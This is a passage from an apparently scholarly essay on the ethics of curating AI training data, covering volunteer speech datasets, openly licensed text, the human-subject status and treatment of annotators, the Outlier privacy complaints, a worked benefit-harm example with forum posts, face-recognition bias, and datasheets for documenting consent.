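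Who volunteers depends more on enthusiasm than on how many people speak a language. The English part of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) contains 3,766 hours from 99,724 people, an average of over two minutes each. The Catalan part is larger, at 3,891 hours from 36,911 people, though Catalan has about ten million speakers and English has an estimated 1.5 billion. Among the English clips whose speakers gave their gender, 71% are by men. Volunteers choose whether to take part, but a project that pays people could recruit them to correct such an imbalance, as Sony tried to do.

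People also speak differently when they read sentences aloud than when they talk. Common Voice now collects spontaneous answers as well, but in December 2025 it again held back the English set because of quality problems. According to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* notice for June 2026, about 40% of the spontaneous recordings were still unchecked, compared with about 25% of the read ones. The recordings are free, but the project needs grants and donations to pay for hosting and staff, and a great deal of unpaid work to check the recordings.

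The volunteers clearly consented to being recorded, but their consent to later uses is less clear. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes how organisers presented the Pashto campaign as a way to make technology accessible rather than as data collection. That honestly describes why many people would want to help, but Common Voice publishes its recordings under CC0, a licence that gives up copyright altogether. A volunteer who wants Pashto speakers to be able to dictate messages may not have considered that a company could use the same recording in a surveillance product.

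Common Voice forbids downloaders from identifying speakers or passing the data on. Mozilla says that since October 2025 downloaders have also had to open an account with Mozilla Data Collective and accept its terms. The project keeps a list of downloaders to help it honour deletion requests, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice dataset*. However, people can contribute without an account, and those who do may find it hard to show which recordings are theirs.

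### Openly licensed text

A curator of text can avoid contacting anyone by using only works whose owners have already allowed reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books and Wikipedia. They accepted works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

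Someone may post another person's book online and label it as free to use, which Kandpal and colleagues call license laundering. They left out several existing collections because they couldn't trust the licence labels. For text from the general web, they searched for pages with a Creative Commons mark, then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand, since a mark may apply only to one photograph on a page. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 470,000 hours of openly licensed video. That is about twelve times as much speech as volunteers had given Common Voice in eight years, which suggests that finding permission people have already given is much easier than asking for it.

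To find out whether the text was good enough, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, both called Comma. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens and compared it with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, such as Meta's first Llama. Comma did better on more than half of the tests. It was strongest on academic knowledge and programming, and weaker on two tests of everyday common sense. Licensed text includes plenty of patents and scientific papers but few personal blogs or posts about hobbies, which help with questions about ordinary life.

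The second model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, also performed well against models trained on the same number of tokens, including Llama 2. But the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. Some of that lead comes from newer methods, so the comparison doesn't measure how much using only licensed text hurt performance. But the licensed collection is too small to supply 36 trillion different tokens.

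The Common Pile shows that, without unlicensed text, developers can train a model that would have been competitive in 2023. It doesn't show that they could build a leading 2026 model the same way. Paying for the missing text would be expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that compensating the people who wrote training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

### What an author's licence cannot give

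An open licence is also weaker than the permission Sony obtained. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the owner of a work may never have thought about AI training when choosing the licence, although most such licences cover media and formats invented later. On some sites, people barely choose a licence at all. For example, under the terms of the code-sharing site GitHub, a comment takes on the licence of the project it is attached to.

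The people described in a text have usually not been asked for their consent. If a woman sues her employer for harassment, the judge's opinion may name her and describe what happened. In the United States that opinion is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it without infringing copyright. But she didn't write it, and suing didn't mean she agreed to help train a language model. The Common Pile draws on 40 million pages of American court decisions. It also includes Wikipedia biographies written by people other than their subjects, and medical papers that may describe individual patients, who might have agreed only to publication in a journal.

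Before training Comma, the researchers replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) with placeholders. This would not remove the woman's name or her account of the harassment.

Sony dealt with this problem by getting a signature from everyone recognisable in a picture and painting out everyone else. Curators of text can't get consent from everyone a text mentions, and requiring it would be a bad rule because politicians could then keep critical biographies out of datasets. Hiding people's identities is more useful, because a model can learn how courts reason about harassment from an opinion in which the curator has changed the name of the woman involved and the details that identify her.

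## Obtaining consent from annotators

A curator can't ask everyone named in a court opinion for permission, but can ask the annotators who label it. Annotators have already agreed to do the job for pay, and sometimes no further consent is needed. But an annotator can also be a research subject, and may know very little about the job when they accept it.

### Data from workers and data about workers

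The US Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, base a test on the word "about". Under this test, a worker is a human subject if the information collected is about the worker, rather than information the worker provides about something else, and the analysis that produces the study's findings is also about the worker.

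Under this test, annotators who tag parts of speech are clearly not subjects. They mark each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and whether "run" is a noun in a particular sentence is a fact about the sentence. The researcher may hold the annotators' payment details but doesn't analyse those details.

The crowdworkers who contributed to a 2015 deception dataset were also clearly human subjects, because both the data and the analysis were about them. Verónica Pérez-Rosas and Rada Mihalcea asked each worker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, and to give details such as their age and gender. They then studied how deception related to age and gender, and trained programs to predict all three.

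It is harder to decide whether annotators are subjects when they make moral judgements. Suppose 500 annotators read short stories, say whether each main character did something wrong, and give their age, gender and religion. The data is about the annotators, because it records what they believe. If the curator compares the answers of different religious groups, the analysis is also about the annotators, so they are subjects. But if the curator only uses the majority answer for each story to train a chatbot, the analysis is arguably about the stories, and the annotators would then not be subjects, even though they answered the same personal questions. A curator who doesn't plan to use the annotators' religion has no good reason to ask for it.

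Kaushik and colleagues defend their test by comparing crowdworkers with researchers. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. A crowdworker who does the same task should therefore also count as a member of the team. If supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one.

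This argument is convincing about the legal category. But a researcher who labels sentences knows what the sentences are for and can stop for the day without losing pay, which a crowdworker often can't. Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace-safety rules to protect annotators who aren't research subjects, but those rules offer less protection to the many annotators whom platforms classify as independent contractors.

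Someone can also be a worker and a subject at once. In one of Kaushik's own experiments, crowdworkers earned $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage. Some earned another $0.15 for each question that an AI model answered incorrectly. The workers were producing a dataset, but the researchers were also studying how the two arrangements affected the questions. By the test, these workers were clearly subjects. But ethics boards don't all agree. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board considered building language datasets exempt from its oversight, even when researchers experimented with ways of collecting the data.

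### How splitting a study can avoid review

Kaushik and colleagues describe what they call a loophole in ethics review. Suppose one university team pays people to write questions and publishes the questions with a random code for each writer. Another team then downloads the dataset and studies the writers. The first team may not need an ethics board's approval because it didn't analyse the writers, and the second may not need it because it never dealt with them and doesn't know who they are. A single team that did both parts would need approval.

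Datasets that identify each worker by a code can be used to study the workers themselves. In 2019 Mor Geva and colleagues used published datasets of this kind and found that models trained on some workers' examples did poorly on examples by other workers. They also trained a program to predict which worker had written a text. The datasets' makers had released them for future research in general, and may not have expected anyone to study the workers.

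Removing names gives the workers some protection from later uses of the data, but it isn't evidence that the team that collected the data treated them well. In another project that Kaushik and colleagues describe, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers classified the workers' offensive language by type. Someone could later use such data to infer which workers were most inclined to a particular kind of abuse, even though they wrote it because the job required it.

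A single team could also split its work into two applications, one to collect information about the workers without analysing it and another to analyse the same information with the names removed. To close the loophole, Kaushik and colleagues propose that the Common Rule should also cover researchers who release information about people they have interacted with, and that boards should consider related studies together.

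The first proposal is easier to apply because a team knows whether it intends to publish a dataset. Reviewing studies together requires researchers to predict their research questions, and in machine learning they often choose these after seeing the data.

### The case for reviewing more annotation work

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) would send many more annotation projects to an ethics board. They call it a "gray area" whether crowdworkers are human subjects, and they expect most annotation tasks to be exempt from full review, but they say the board must grant the exemption, not the researchers themselves. Kaushik and colleagues describe the paper as treating all crowdworkers as human subjects, which overstates its position.

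Shmueli and colleagues also think that more labels contain information about the worker than researchers assume. Emotion labels may reveal the worker's own mood, and hate speech labels may reveal their politics. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, automatically gives researchers each worker's completion time and permanent ID, which Amazon links to the worker's name, email address and bank account. Shmueli and colleagues therefore count the ID as identifiable private information, and say that a researcher who obtains it needs at least an initial review, even if the task is tagging nouns.

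"Beyond Fair Pay: Ethical Implications of NLP Crowdsourcing" (2021) covers the 6,776 papers that three leading conferences on language technology accepted from 2015 to 2020, 703 of which used crowdworkers. Only 14 of these (2%) mentioned a review or exemption by an ethics board, while 122 (17%) discussed payment. Some researchers may have obtained a review without mentioning it, and others may not have needed one. The count also ends in 2020, so it doesn't cover current practice. But it suggests that few researchers in the field thought of annotators as people whom a study might harm.

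Shmueli and colleagues warn that sending every annotation project to a review board could discourage university research and favour companies, which usually don't need such approval. A sensible compromise would be for the board to do a quick check whenever labels depend on the annotator's opinions or experience, the material is disturbing, or the researcher keeps personal details. A project in which annotators tag nouns in children's poems and are identified only by random codes needs little more than a fair contract.

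### What annotators should be told

Even a fair contract requires the curator to describe the work honestly. For the moral-judgement task, a notice could be as short as this:

> You will read 50 short stories and say whether the main character did something wrong. We will use the answers to train a chatbot and to study how moral views differ between groups. Five stories describe violence and two describe sexual assault. You can skip any story or stop at any time, and we will pay you for the time you have spent. The whole task takes about 40 minutes and pays $12. We will record your answers, how long you take, your age group and, if you choose to give it, your religion. We will publish each person's answers separately under a random code. Anyone will be able to download them and use them for other purposes, and we can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

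Workers often aren't told whom they are labelling data for or how it will be used, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. A client may have commercial reasons to stay anonymous, but the curator can still say that the labels will train a chatbot or a face-recognition program. Many annotators care how their work is used. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 54% were concerned about surveillance. Some might turn down a project if they knew it was for surveillance. In the few experiments where explaining the exact purpose would change people's answers, the researcher can describe it in general terms first and explain the rest afterwards.

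The notice gives the expected time as well as the pay, because annotators can't judge the pay per task without knowing how long a task takes. Shmueli and colleagues found that many papers reported the cost per task or for the whole dataset but not the hourly pay.

Curators who plan to publish each annotator's answers separately need to explain this specifically, because annotators may expect the curator to combine the answers into one label per story. A combined label reveals almost nothing about any one person, but an annotator's separate answers form a record of their moral views. Researchers have good reasons to want the separate answers, since a majority label doesn't show that a minority found a story offensive.

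### Disturbing material

Workers have to sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene images to teach an AI system to write autopsy reports, the AFP reporter Rojas writes in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Annotation has long carried a risk of distress. Shmueli and colleagues cite an account from 2000 of annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, who had nightmares about their work and felt overwhelmed. They were labelling ordinary broadcast news. The consortium arranged activities to relieve their stress.

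More recent accounts are similar. Data workers "consistently report" forms of psychological distress, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Such reports are good evidence that the harm occurs, but they don't show how common it is or how much of it comes from the material rather than from low pay and insecurity. Many workers have little help with it. Only 23% of those in the CWA survey had health insurance from their employer. Appen, a large annotation company, says it offers contributors counselling, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*.

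A warning lets people avoid material they already know would upset them, but they can't predict from it how they will feel after the thousandth picture. A curator who relies on consent given at the start should therefore also let annotators stop without losing what they have earned. Limiting daily exposure and blurring pictures until the annotator chooses to look also help. Shmueli and colleagues' reading of the Common Rule suggests that a task requiring many hours of work on violent images may exceed minimal risk, and a review board should examine it more closely.

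### Identifying annotators from their labels

In 2013 researchers showed that a Mechanical Turk worker's ID could be used to find the worker's name. Amazon used the same ID for the worker's account elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for it could turn up their product reviews. Shmueli and colleagues found that researchers had nevertheless published worker IDs, in one case in a chart that ranked the workers.

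Replacing the IDs with random codes prevents that search, but each code still links all of one person's answers, and personal details make that person easier to pick out. Suppose the curator of the 500 moral judgements publishes each annotator's exact age (50 possible values), gender (two) and country (20), which gives 2,000 possible combinations. If annotators were spread evenly over them, a given annotator would have a unique combination with probability (1 − 1/2,000)^499, or about 78%. Replacing exact ages with five age bands and countries with four world regions would leave only 40 combinations, and almost certainly nobody would have a unique one. Real annotators cluster in certain countries and age groups, so fewer than 78% would be unique with the exact details, and a few might still be unique with the broader categories.

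Even with a unique record, a stranger would need to know who took part to identify an annotator. A colleague or relative who knows that someone did the task might find their answers in minutes. Written answers are riskier than ratings, because AI agents can identify some people from what they write. A deception dataset, for example, might contain seven true statements about each writer's life, which an agent could search for. Ratings from one to five reveal much less. Before release, curators should test whether an agent can identify people from their written answers, and they should publish personal details only in broad groups.

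### Pay and voluntariness

Pay compensates annotators for their time, but it doesn't inform them about the work or give the curator permission to publish information such as their religion. Shmueli and colleagues point out that researchers commonly pay human subjects, and that being paid doesn't stop them from being subjects. For part-of-speech tagging, though, a curator needs no further consent once an annotator accepts a clearly described job at a fair rate.

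Low pay and a lack of other work are more often the problem for annotators than the high payments that medical ethicists worry will tempt people to take risks. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, finds that data work is concentrated in places with few jobs and high youth unemployment. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, cites reports that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars earned less than the legal minimum wage. It also cites a platform that made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

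Someone who needs the money and has few choices can still make a sensible decision to take a job. If needing the money made free consent impossible, as some people conclude, a curator could ethically hire only people who were already comfortable, which would leave poorer workers worse off. But when workers have few choices, their acceptance is weak evidence that the terms are fair, so the curator has to make the terms fair rather than rely on that acceptance.

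Annotators' financial situations also vary. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, England, who was looking for extra income before starting a PhD when he saw an advertisement in 2024 for Outlier, a platform for training AI. He could presumably turn down a task more easily than someone who supports a family on the work.

A curator can protect both by making pay and future work depend only on what the job requires. An annotator who won't read the stories can't expect the $12, but one who won't state their religion should still receive it and get the next task. Sony followed a similar principle when it let people who withdrew from its photograph collection keep their pay.

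### The Outlier complaints

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints about Outlier, an AI training platform owned by the US company Scale AI. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb alleges that Scale collects huge amounts of personal data and forces workers to undergo invasive biometric checks to earn money. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb, but each complaint concerns only one of them.

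According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), the complaints allege that advertising and analytics tools track people while they work, that workers must pass repeated face checks by a company called Persona, and that Scale left requests for personal data unanswered. The Dutch complaint says that on 22 May 2026 a worker's device connected to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

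Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. These are reasonable aims. For example, a client who pays for a doctor's judgement needs to know that a doctor gave it. But these aims seem a weaker justification for sending details of someone's work to an advertising network, if that happened.

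Scale's own documents also complicate its appeal to consent. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) bases the company's identity checks on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, not on consent. The company also says it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. If regulators decide the face checks use biometric data to identify people, Scale would need a further exception, such as explicit consent. A worker who can't earn anything without passing the check could hardly give that consent freely.

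Screen monitoring raises the same problem. The newsletter article *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice from Scale about a tool that captures workers' screens roughly once a minute on some projects. Scale says in the notice that it doesn't rely on GDPR consent for this monitoring. Workers may refuse and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require monitoring.

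Other platforms reserve similar powers. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to record a worker's whole screen and use the camera to track their face and eyes during a task. A curator who hires annotators through a platform can ask what it records and who receives the data, include the answer in the notice to annotators, and use another platform if the platform won't answer.

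## Weighing benefits against harms

A curator who hires annotators on fair terms may still be giving them posts by people nobody asked. The usual defence is that the dataset will do more good than harm. It is hard to assess in that form, because it leaves out who gains, who is at risk and what else the curator could have built. The *Belmont Report* asked medical researchers to assess risks and benefits systematically, and a curator can do the same in six steps:

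1. Name the benefit and the people who will receive it.
2. Describe several ways to build the dataset, including a smaller one, one made with consent, a synthetic one and not building it at all.
3. For each design, estimate each harm by multiplying the number of people exposed by the probability that the harm reaches any one of them, and then by its severity.
4. Ask how much the extra data in the larger designs adds.
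5. Find out who bears the harm, and whether they also get the benefit.
6. Set limits that no benefit can override.

In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recommend that curators start by writing a purpose statement, before they collect any data. It should cover why they want the data, what the data should contain, who may use it and for what. A curator who writes the statement afterwards can adjust the purpose to fit whatever they collected. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues add that other researchers could review the statement in advance, as some journals review a study's design before there are any results.

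Benefits are uncertain too, so a curator who multiplies a harm by its probability should also multiply the benefit by the chance that somebody builds the promised tool and that it works.

Without the limits, a large enough promised benefit could justify any harm. A one-in-a-million chance of curing 100 million people equals 100 expected cures, which might seem to outweigh the harm of publishing a few dozen medical files.

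### An invented example: posts from a depression forum

In this invented example, a public forum has 80,000 members, who have written two million posts. A university team wants to train a program to spot posts by people in danger of harming themselves, so that volunteer moderators can answer those posts first. The benefit is that these people would get a reply within an hour instead of waiting until the next day.

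The team could publish all the posts with the usernames removed. If each author then has a 2% chance of someone working out who they are, the team should expect 1,600 people to be identified. Redacting towns, employers, dates and similar details might cut the risk to 0.2% and the expected number to 160, though the program would learn a little less from the redacted posts.

Alternatively, the team could message every member and use only the posts of those who agree. If 6,000 agree and the risk stays at 2%, the expected number is 120. The team could also have a language model write artificial posts. These would expose no member of the forum, provided the model hadn't been trained on the forum's posts, but they might not read much like posts by people in danger.

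To compare the designs, the team needs to decide how bad it is for someone to be identified. In the table, severity is the number of faster replies that would make up for identifying one person. To score a design, the team multiplies the severity by the number of people identified and subtracts the result from the number of faster replies.

| Design | Faster replies | People identified | Score at severity 0.05 | At 1 | At 4 | At 10 |
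|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, usernames removed | 1,000 | 1,600 | 920 | −600 | −5,400 | −15,000 |
| All posts, redacted | 900 | 160 | 892 | 740 | 260 | −700 |
| 6,000 consenting authors | 800 | 120 | 794 | 680 | 320 | −400 |
| Synthetic posts | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The best design depends on how severe the harm of being identified is. Publishing everything is best only when severity is below about 0.07, where identifying someone hardly matters. Redacted posts are best from there up to 2.5, posts by consenting authors from 2.5 to 5, and synthetic posts above 5. Any single severity value is an average over people who would be affected very differently. A teacher whose school finds the posts might lose their job, while someone who already talks openly about their depression might lose nothing.

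The value of accuracy can also change the ranking. Suppose the moderators are so busy that only 30% of the faster replies would happen. At severity 1, the redacted design then scores 110 and the consenting-authors design scores 120, so asking for consent ranks higher.

The scores don't yet include a penalty for using people's posts without asking. Someone who thinks unnoticed use is harmless will leave them as they are. But if the team subtracts a thousandth of a point for each of the 80,000 people it didn't ask, the redacted design loses 80 points and scores lower than the consenting-authors design at severity 1.

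### Checking the estimates

The team can test some of its guesses against evidence. A 2% risk is plausible but could be far too low. Lermen and colleagues tried to match the same person's comments across different film communities on Reddit, and found 2.8% of the matches while keeping 99% of their guesses correct. When they linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles at the same precision, they found 45.1% of the matches. Neither figure applies directly to a depression forum, because the Hacker News users had made themselves easy to find and the film test linked accounts to each other rather than to names.

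The assumed tenfold cut in risk from redaction looks optimistic. In Wen and Li's test, models could still identify about 85% of the people they had already identified after the names were masked. If redaction left 85% of the forum's risk in place, the expected number of people identified would be 1,360 instead of 160, and the redacted design would score −460 at severity 1. A team that also removed towns, jobs and dates should do better, but it would have to try to identify people in the redacted posts before relying on the 0.2% figure.

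The team can find out what more data adds by training the program on posts by 1,000 consenting authors, then 3,000, then 6,000. If the last 3,000 authors barely improve it, another 74,000 probably wouldn't help much either. They might still help it recognise posts by people in the greatest danger, who may be the least likely to answer a message asking for consent, so the team should check separately how well it recognises those posts.

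It should also look for better designs before debating how severe the harms are. Redacting the posts of the 6,000 consenting authors might reduce the expected number of people identified to 12. The team could also keep the posts private and release only the trained program, after checking that it doesn't repeat passages from them.

Members who have a rare illness or an unusual job, or who live in a small village, would be easier to identify than others, and may be no more likely to need a faster reply. The team could protect them by leaving out their most revealing posts. Whatever the scores, the team should also exclude anyone who has refused, leave out the section for under-18s, and forbid insurers and employers to use the program.

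### Which benefits need other people's data

A program that detects threats or harassment has to learn from examples, and people who send such messages are unlikely to let a curator use them. This is a good reason not to require the sender's permission. But the messages also reveal something about the person who received them, and the curator can often ask that person for permission.

Medical tools can fail patients who are missing from the data. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) give the example of programs that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Developers need photographs of many kinds of skin and have to test the program separately on each group of patients. This need justifies collecting the photographs, but clinics can ask for patients' consent before taking them. Fan and colleagues measured only a small gain from adding text from medical websites that had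 refused AI crawlers, and they didn't test whether patients would benefit.

Blind people can use automatic captions to find out what a picture shows. In *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, Xiang (2022) warns that caption programs can learn stereotypes from their training pictures. In the COCO dataset, keyboards and computer mice appear more often with men, so a program trained on it may describe a woman at a computer as "a man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer". A blind reader might miss this mistake, which a sighted reader would notice. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem, so a curator who cites accessibility as the benefit has to show that the new data covers what the old data lacked.

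Open datasets also let outsiders check what companies do. Lucy Satheesan, a student, tested the face detection in Proctorio, a program that watches students during exams, and found that it worked less well on Black faces. Satheesan used FairFace, a collection of Flickr pictures whose subjects hadn't consented. Students had few other ways to get evidence against the software. Since 2025, though, auditors have been able to run similar tests with Sony's FHIBE pictures, whose subjects consented, so this benefit is now a weaker reason to scrape another face dataset.

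Openness also helps people audit the data. Hong and colleagues could find passports in CommonPool because its curators had published it. A company with a similar private collection could hold as many without outsiders knowing. But publication also gave those passports to everyone who downloaded the dataset. A curator could get much of the benefit with less risk by giving access only to auditors who apply for it.

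Researchers outside the large firms benefit most from free data, because few of them could afford to collect pictures as Sony did. Sharing the cost is one alternative to scraping. Jo and Gebru describe how archives form consortia to pool their resources. Xiang thinks a trusted organisation could do the same for pictures, since a consent form that is legal in every country costs as much to draft for a thousand pictures as for a million. Running such a scheme wouldn't be easy. Microsoft opened a platform called Trove in 2020 to collect pictures responsibly, and closed it in November 2021 after gathering a little over 60,000.

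### Groups that a dataset can harm by leaving out or including

Members of under-represented groups have reason to worry both when a curator includes them in a dataset and when a curator leaves them out. Xiang describes people as wanting to be "unseen" by AI, so that nobody can track them, but also not wanting to be "mis-seen", which happens when AI makes mistakes about them. These wishes conflict because developers usually need pictures of a group to reduce mistakes about it.

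Some of these mistakes waste people's time. When Florida used face recognition to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, people the system couldn't verify had to wait two to six hours for a video call. Other mistakes are dangerous, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a pedestrian. Andrews and colleagues cite research in which pedestrian-detection programs were more precise for people with lighter skin.

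Mistakes by police systems can put people in jail. Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a false face-recognition match, and paid almost $5,000 to defend himself before the case collapsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that most wrongful arrests of this kind have involved non-white people, but it also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who was wrongly held for nearly six months by police.

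The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how unequal such mistakes can be in the software that British police use to search the national database for a suspect's face. The testers searched for pictures of 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs. Users can set a threshold for how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match.

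| Group | Searches with a false match at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches found at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

(The middle column covers searches for people who weren't in the collection.)

At the lower threshold, 9.9% of searches for Black women produced a false match, compared with 0.4% for Black men, though the test included only 60 Black women. At the higher threshold, there were no false matches for any group. The police could therefore have removed these errors by using the higher threshold, without any new training pictures, but they would have missed about 8% of correct matches. Photographs from real investigations are often worse than those in this test, so the same threshold might not work as well in practice.

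A curator who collects more faces to make a facial recognition system fairer can't be sure that the police will use it fairly. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Although officers review the software's suggestions before acting on them, people who gave their pictures to reduce bias would have achieved little.

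Greater accuracy can also make surveillance more effective. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe how US immigration agents in Minnesota used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan people's faces and search for them in government databases. With a more accurate app, agents might stop fewer people by mistake, but they would also find more of the people they were looking for. Someone who thinks the searches themselves are wrong has a good reason not to help improve the app.

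Consent from the people pictured doesn't prevent harm to others. Andrews and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers obtained informed consent and then trained a program to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Such a program could help the Chinese government monitor Uyghurs who never took part in the study.

Xiang would reduce the conflict by treating the pictures that developers use to build a system differently from those it searches. A face search can only find people in the database it searches, so an unnamed stranger's picture in a training set doesn't let the police find that stranger. Xiang accepts that reverse image search has made it easier to name the people in such pictures. The distinction also protects the group less than the individual, since the stranger's picture may help the system recognise other people who look similar.

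Whether to include a group therefore depends on what the system is for. Almost everyone gains if a car detects them, and a pedestrian detector doesn't need to identify them. But members of a group may reasonably object to police face searches, whether the system is biased or accurate. Keeping their pictures out of the training data won't prevent these searches because, as Xiang points out, poor accuracy on people of colour hasn't stopped police from using face recognition on them. A ban would protect them better. The hardest cases are general-purpose face detectors, which can be used in a camera's autofocus or a surveillance system. A curator can forbid surveillance in the licence, as Sony did for law enforcement, but has to rely on users to obey.

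A curator who decides to include a group can still treat its members badly. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to correct racial bias by recruiting homeless people of colour, who could not easily refuse the money. FairFace's curators had crowdworkers guess the race, age and gender of the people in the pictures, and discarded a picture if no two workers agreed. Xiang worries that this could remove many multiracial, non-binary and transgender people from a dataset meant to be diverse.

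Synthetic faces avoid some of these problems, but the programs that generate them normally learn from large numbers of real pictures, so someone still has to decide whether the people pictured should have been asked for consent. Faces generated from scans of only a few people may lack the variety the developers wanted.

### Objections to weighing

Nobody can list everything people will do with a published dataset. An insurer might use the forum posts to train a program that guesses from ordinary emails who is depressed, which could harm people who have never visited the forum. The team can't reliably estimate the probability of that, but it can prefer designs that let it change its mind later. If it shares the posts with three hospitals and nothing goes wrong, it can then share them more widely, but it can't take back posts it has published. It can also ask how large an unknown harm would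 have to be to change the ranking. At severity 1, the redacted design leads by only 60 points, so even a small chance of serious misuse could change the ranking.

Curators also have a stake in the result of their own assessment. A team that had already decided to publish everything could justify that decision by setting the severity at 0.05. Jo and Gebru contrast machine learning with archives, which employ full-time curators to weigh the risks and benefits of collecting material, have codes of conduct, and assign several people to check what goes in. Archivists also want good collections, so these practices only reduce the problem. The forum team could ask members how bad it would be to be identified, have an outsider estimate the risk, and publish the figures so that critics can redo the calculation.

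The team doesn't need an exact exchange rate between a lost job and a faster reply, which some people think can't sensibly be measured on the same scale. To choose between the redacted posts and the consenting authors, it only has to decide whether identifying someone is worse than delaying two or three replies. If publishing the posts wouldn't improve the program, it doesn't have to make even that comparison, because keeping them private is safer and doesn't harm the people in danger.

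Adding up points gives a stranger result when very many people each have a very small complaint. If the team subtracted a hundredth of a point for each of the 80,000 members it hadn't asked, the redacted design would lose 800 points, so their mild annoyance would count for as much as a faster reply for 800 people in danger. Many philosophers deny that trivial complaints can add up to outweigh serious ones. Someone who agrees should ask whether any one member has a serious complaint about not being asked, instead of subtracting points for the lack of permission.

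One objection is that a benefit to others can't replace permission at all. A hospital may not put a patient in a drug trial without consent, even if the results would help thousands of people. If the forum's members have a similar right to decide how their posts are used, the team can't override it by helping other people.

The objection is convincing when the use could seriously harm the person, as it could here, but it goes too far if it covers every use of information about people. Health agencies, for example, count infections without asking each patient. They don't need to ask, partly because the risk to each person is small and the work is important. Weighing benefits against harms can therefore help decide whether a low-risk use needs permission, but it can't make a refusal count as consent.

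The forum's operator could message all 80,000 members in an afternoon, so the team can't claim that asking is impossible. If the team accepts the objection, it should use only the posts of members who agree, even at a severity where the redacted design scores higher. In the example, 100 people in danger would then wait until the next day for a reply. The team should explain this when it asks members for their posts, since some may agree for that reason.

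## Documenting the judgement

A hospital that receives the depression-forum posts can't know whether the team weighed benefits against harms carefully unless the team writes down what it did. A useful record shows whom the team asked for consent, whom it didn't ask and why, which harms it considered, which other designs it rejected, and who made the decision. Several standard forms cover parts of this, and researchers often have to complete one before they can publish.

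### Datasheets and data statements

Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, giving its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that curators do the same for datasets. Curators answer questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what others may use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The paper advises curators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

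When a dataset concerns people, the curator also has to state:

- whether the data came from the people themselves or from somewhere else, such as a website
- whether the curator notified those people, and in exactly what words
- whether they consented, and to exactly what words
- whether they can revoke their consent later, or for certain uses
- whether anyone has analysed the dataset's potential impact on data subjects, and what they found
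- whether an ethics board reviewed the project
- whether there is a limit on how long the curator may keep the data.

Readers can use the exact wording of the consent to judge whether people agreed to this dataset or only to something vaguer. But the curator has to give details only when the answer is yes. Someone who asked nobody for consent can just write "No". The datasheet has no question about why consent wasn't sought, which alternatives were rejected, or who approved the release.

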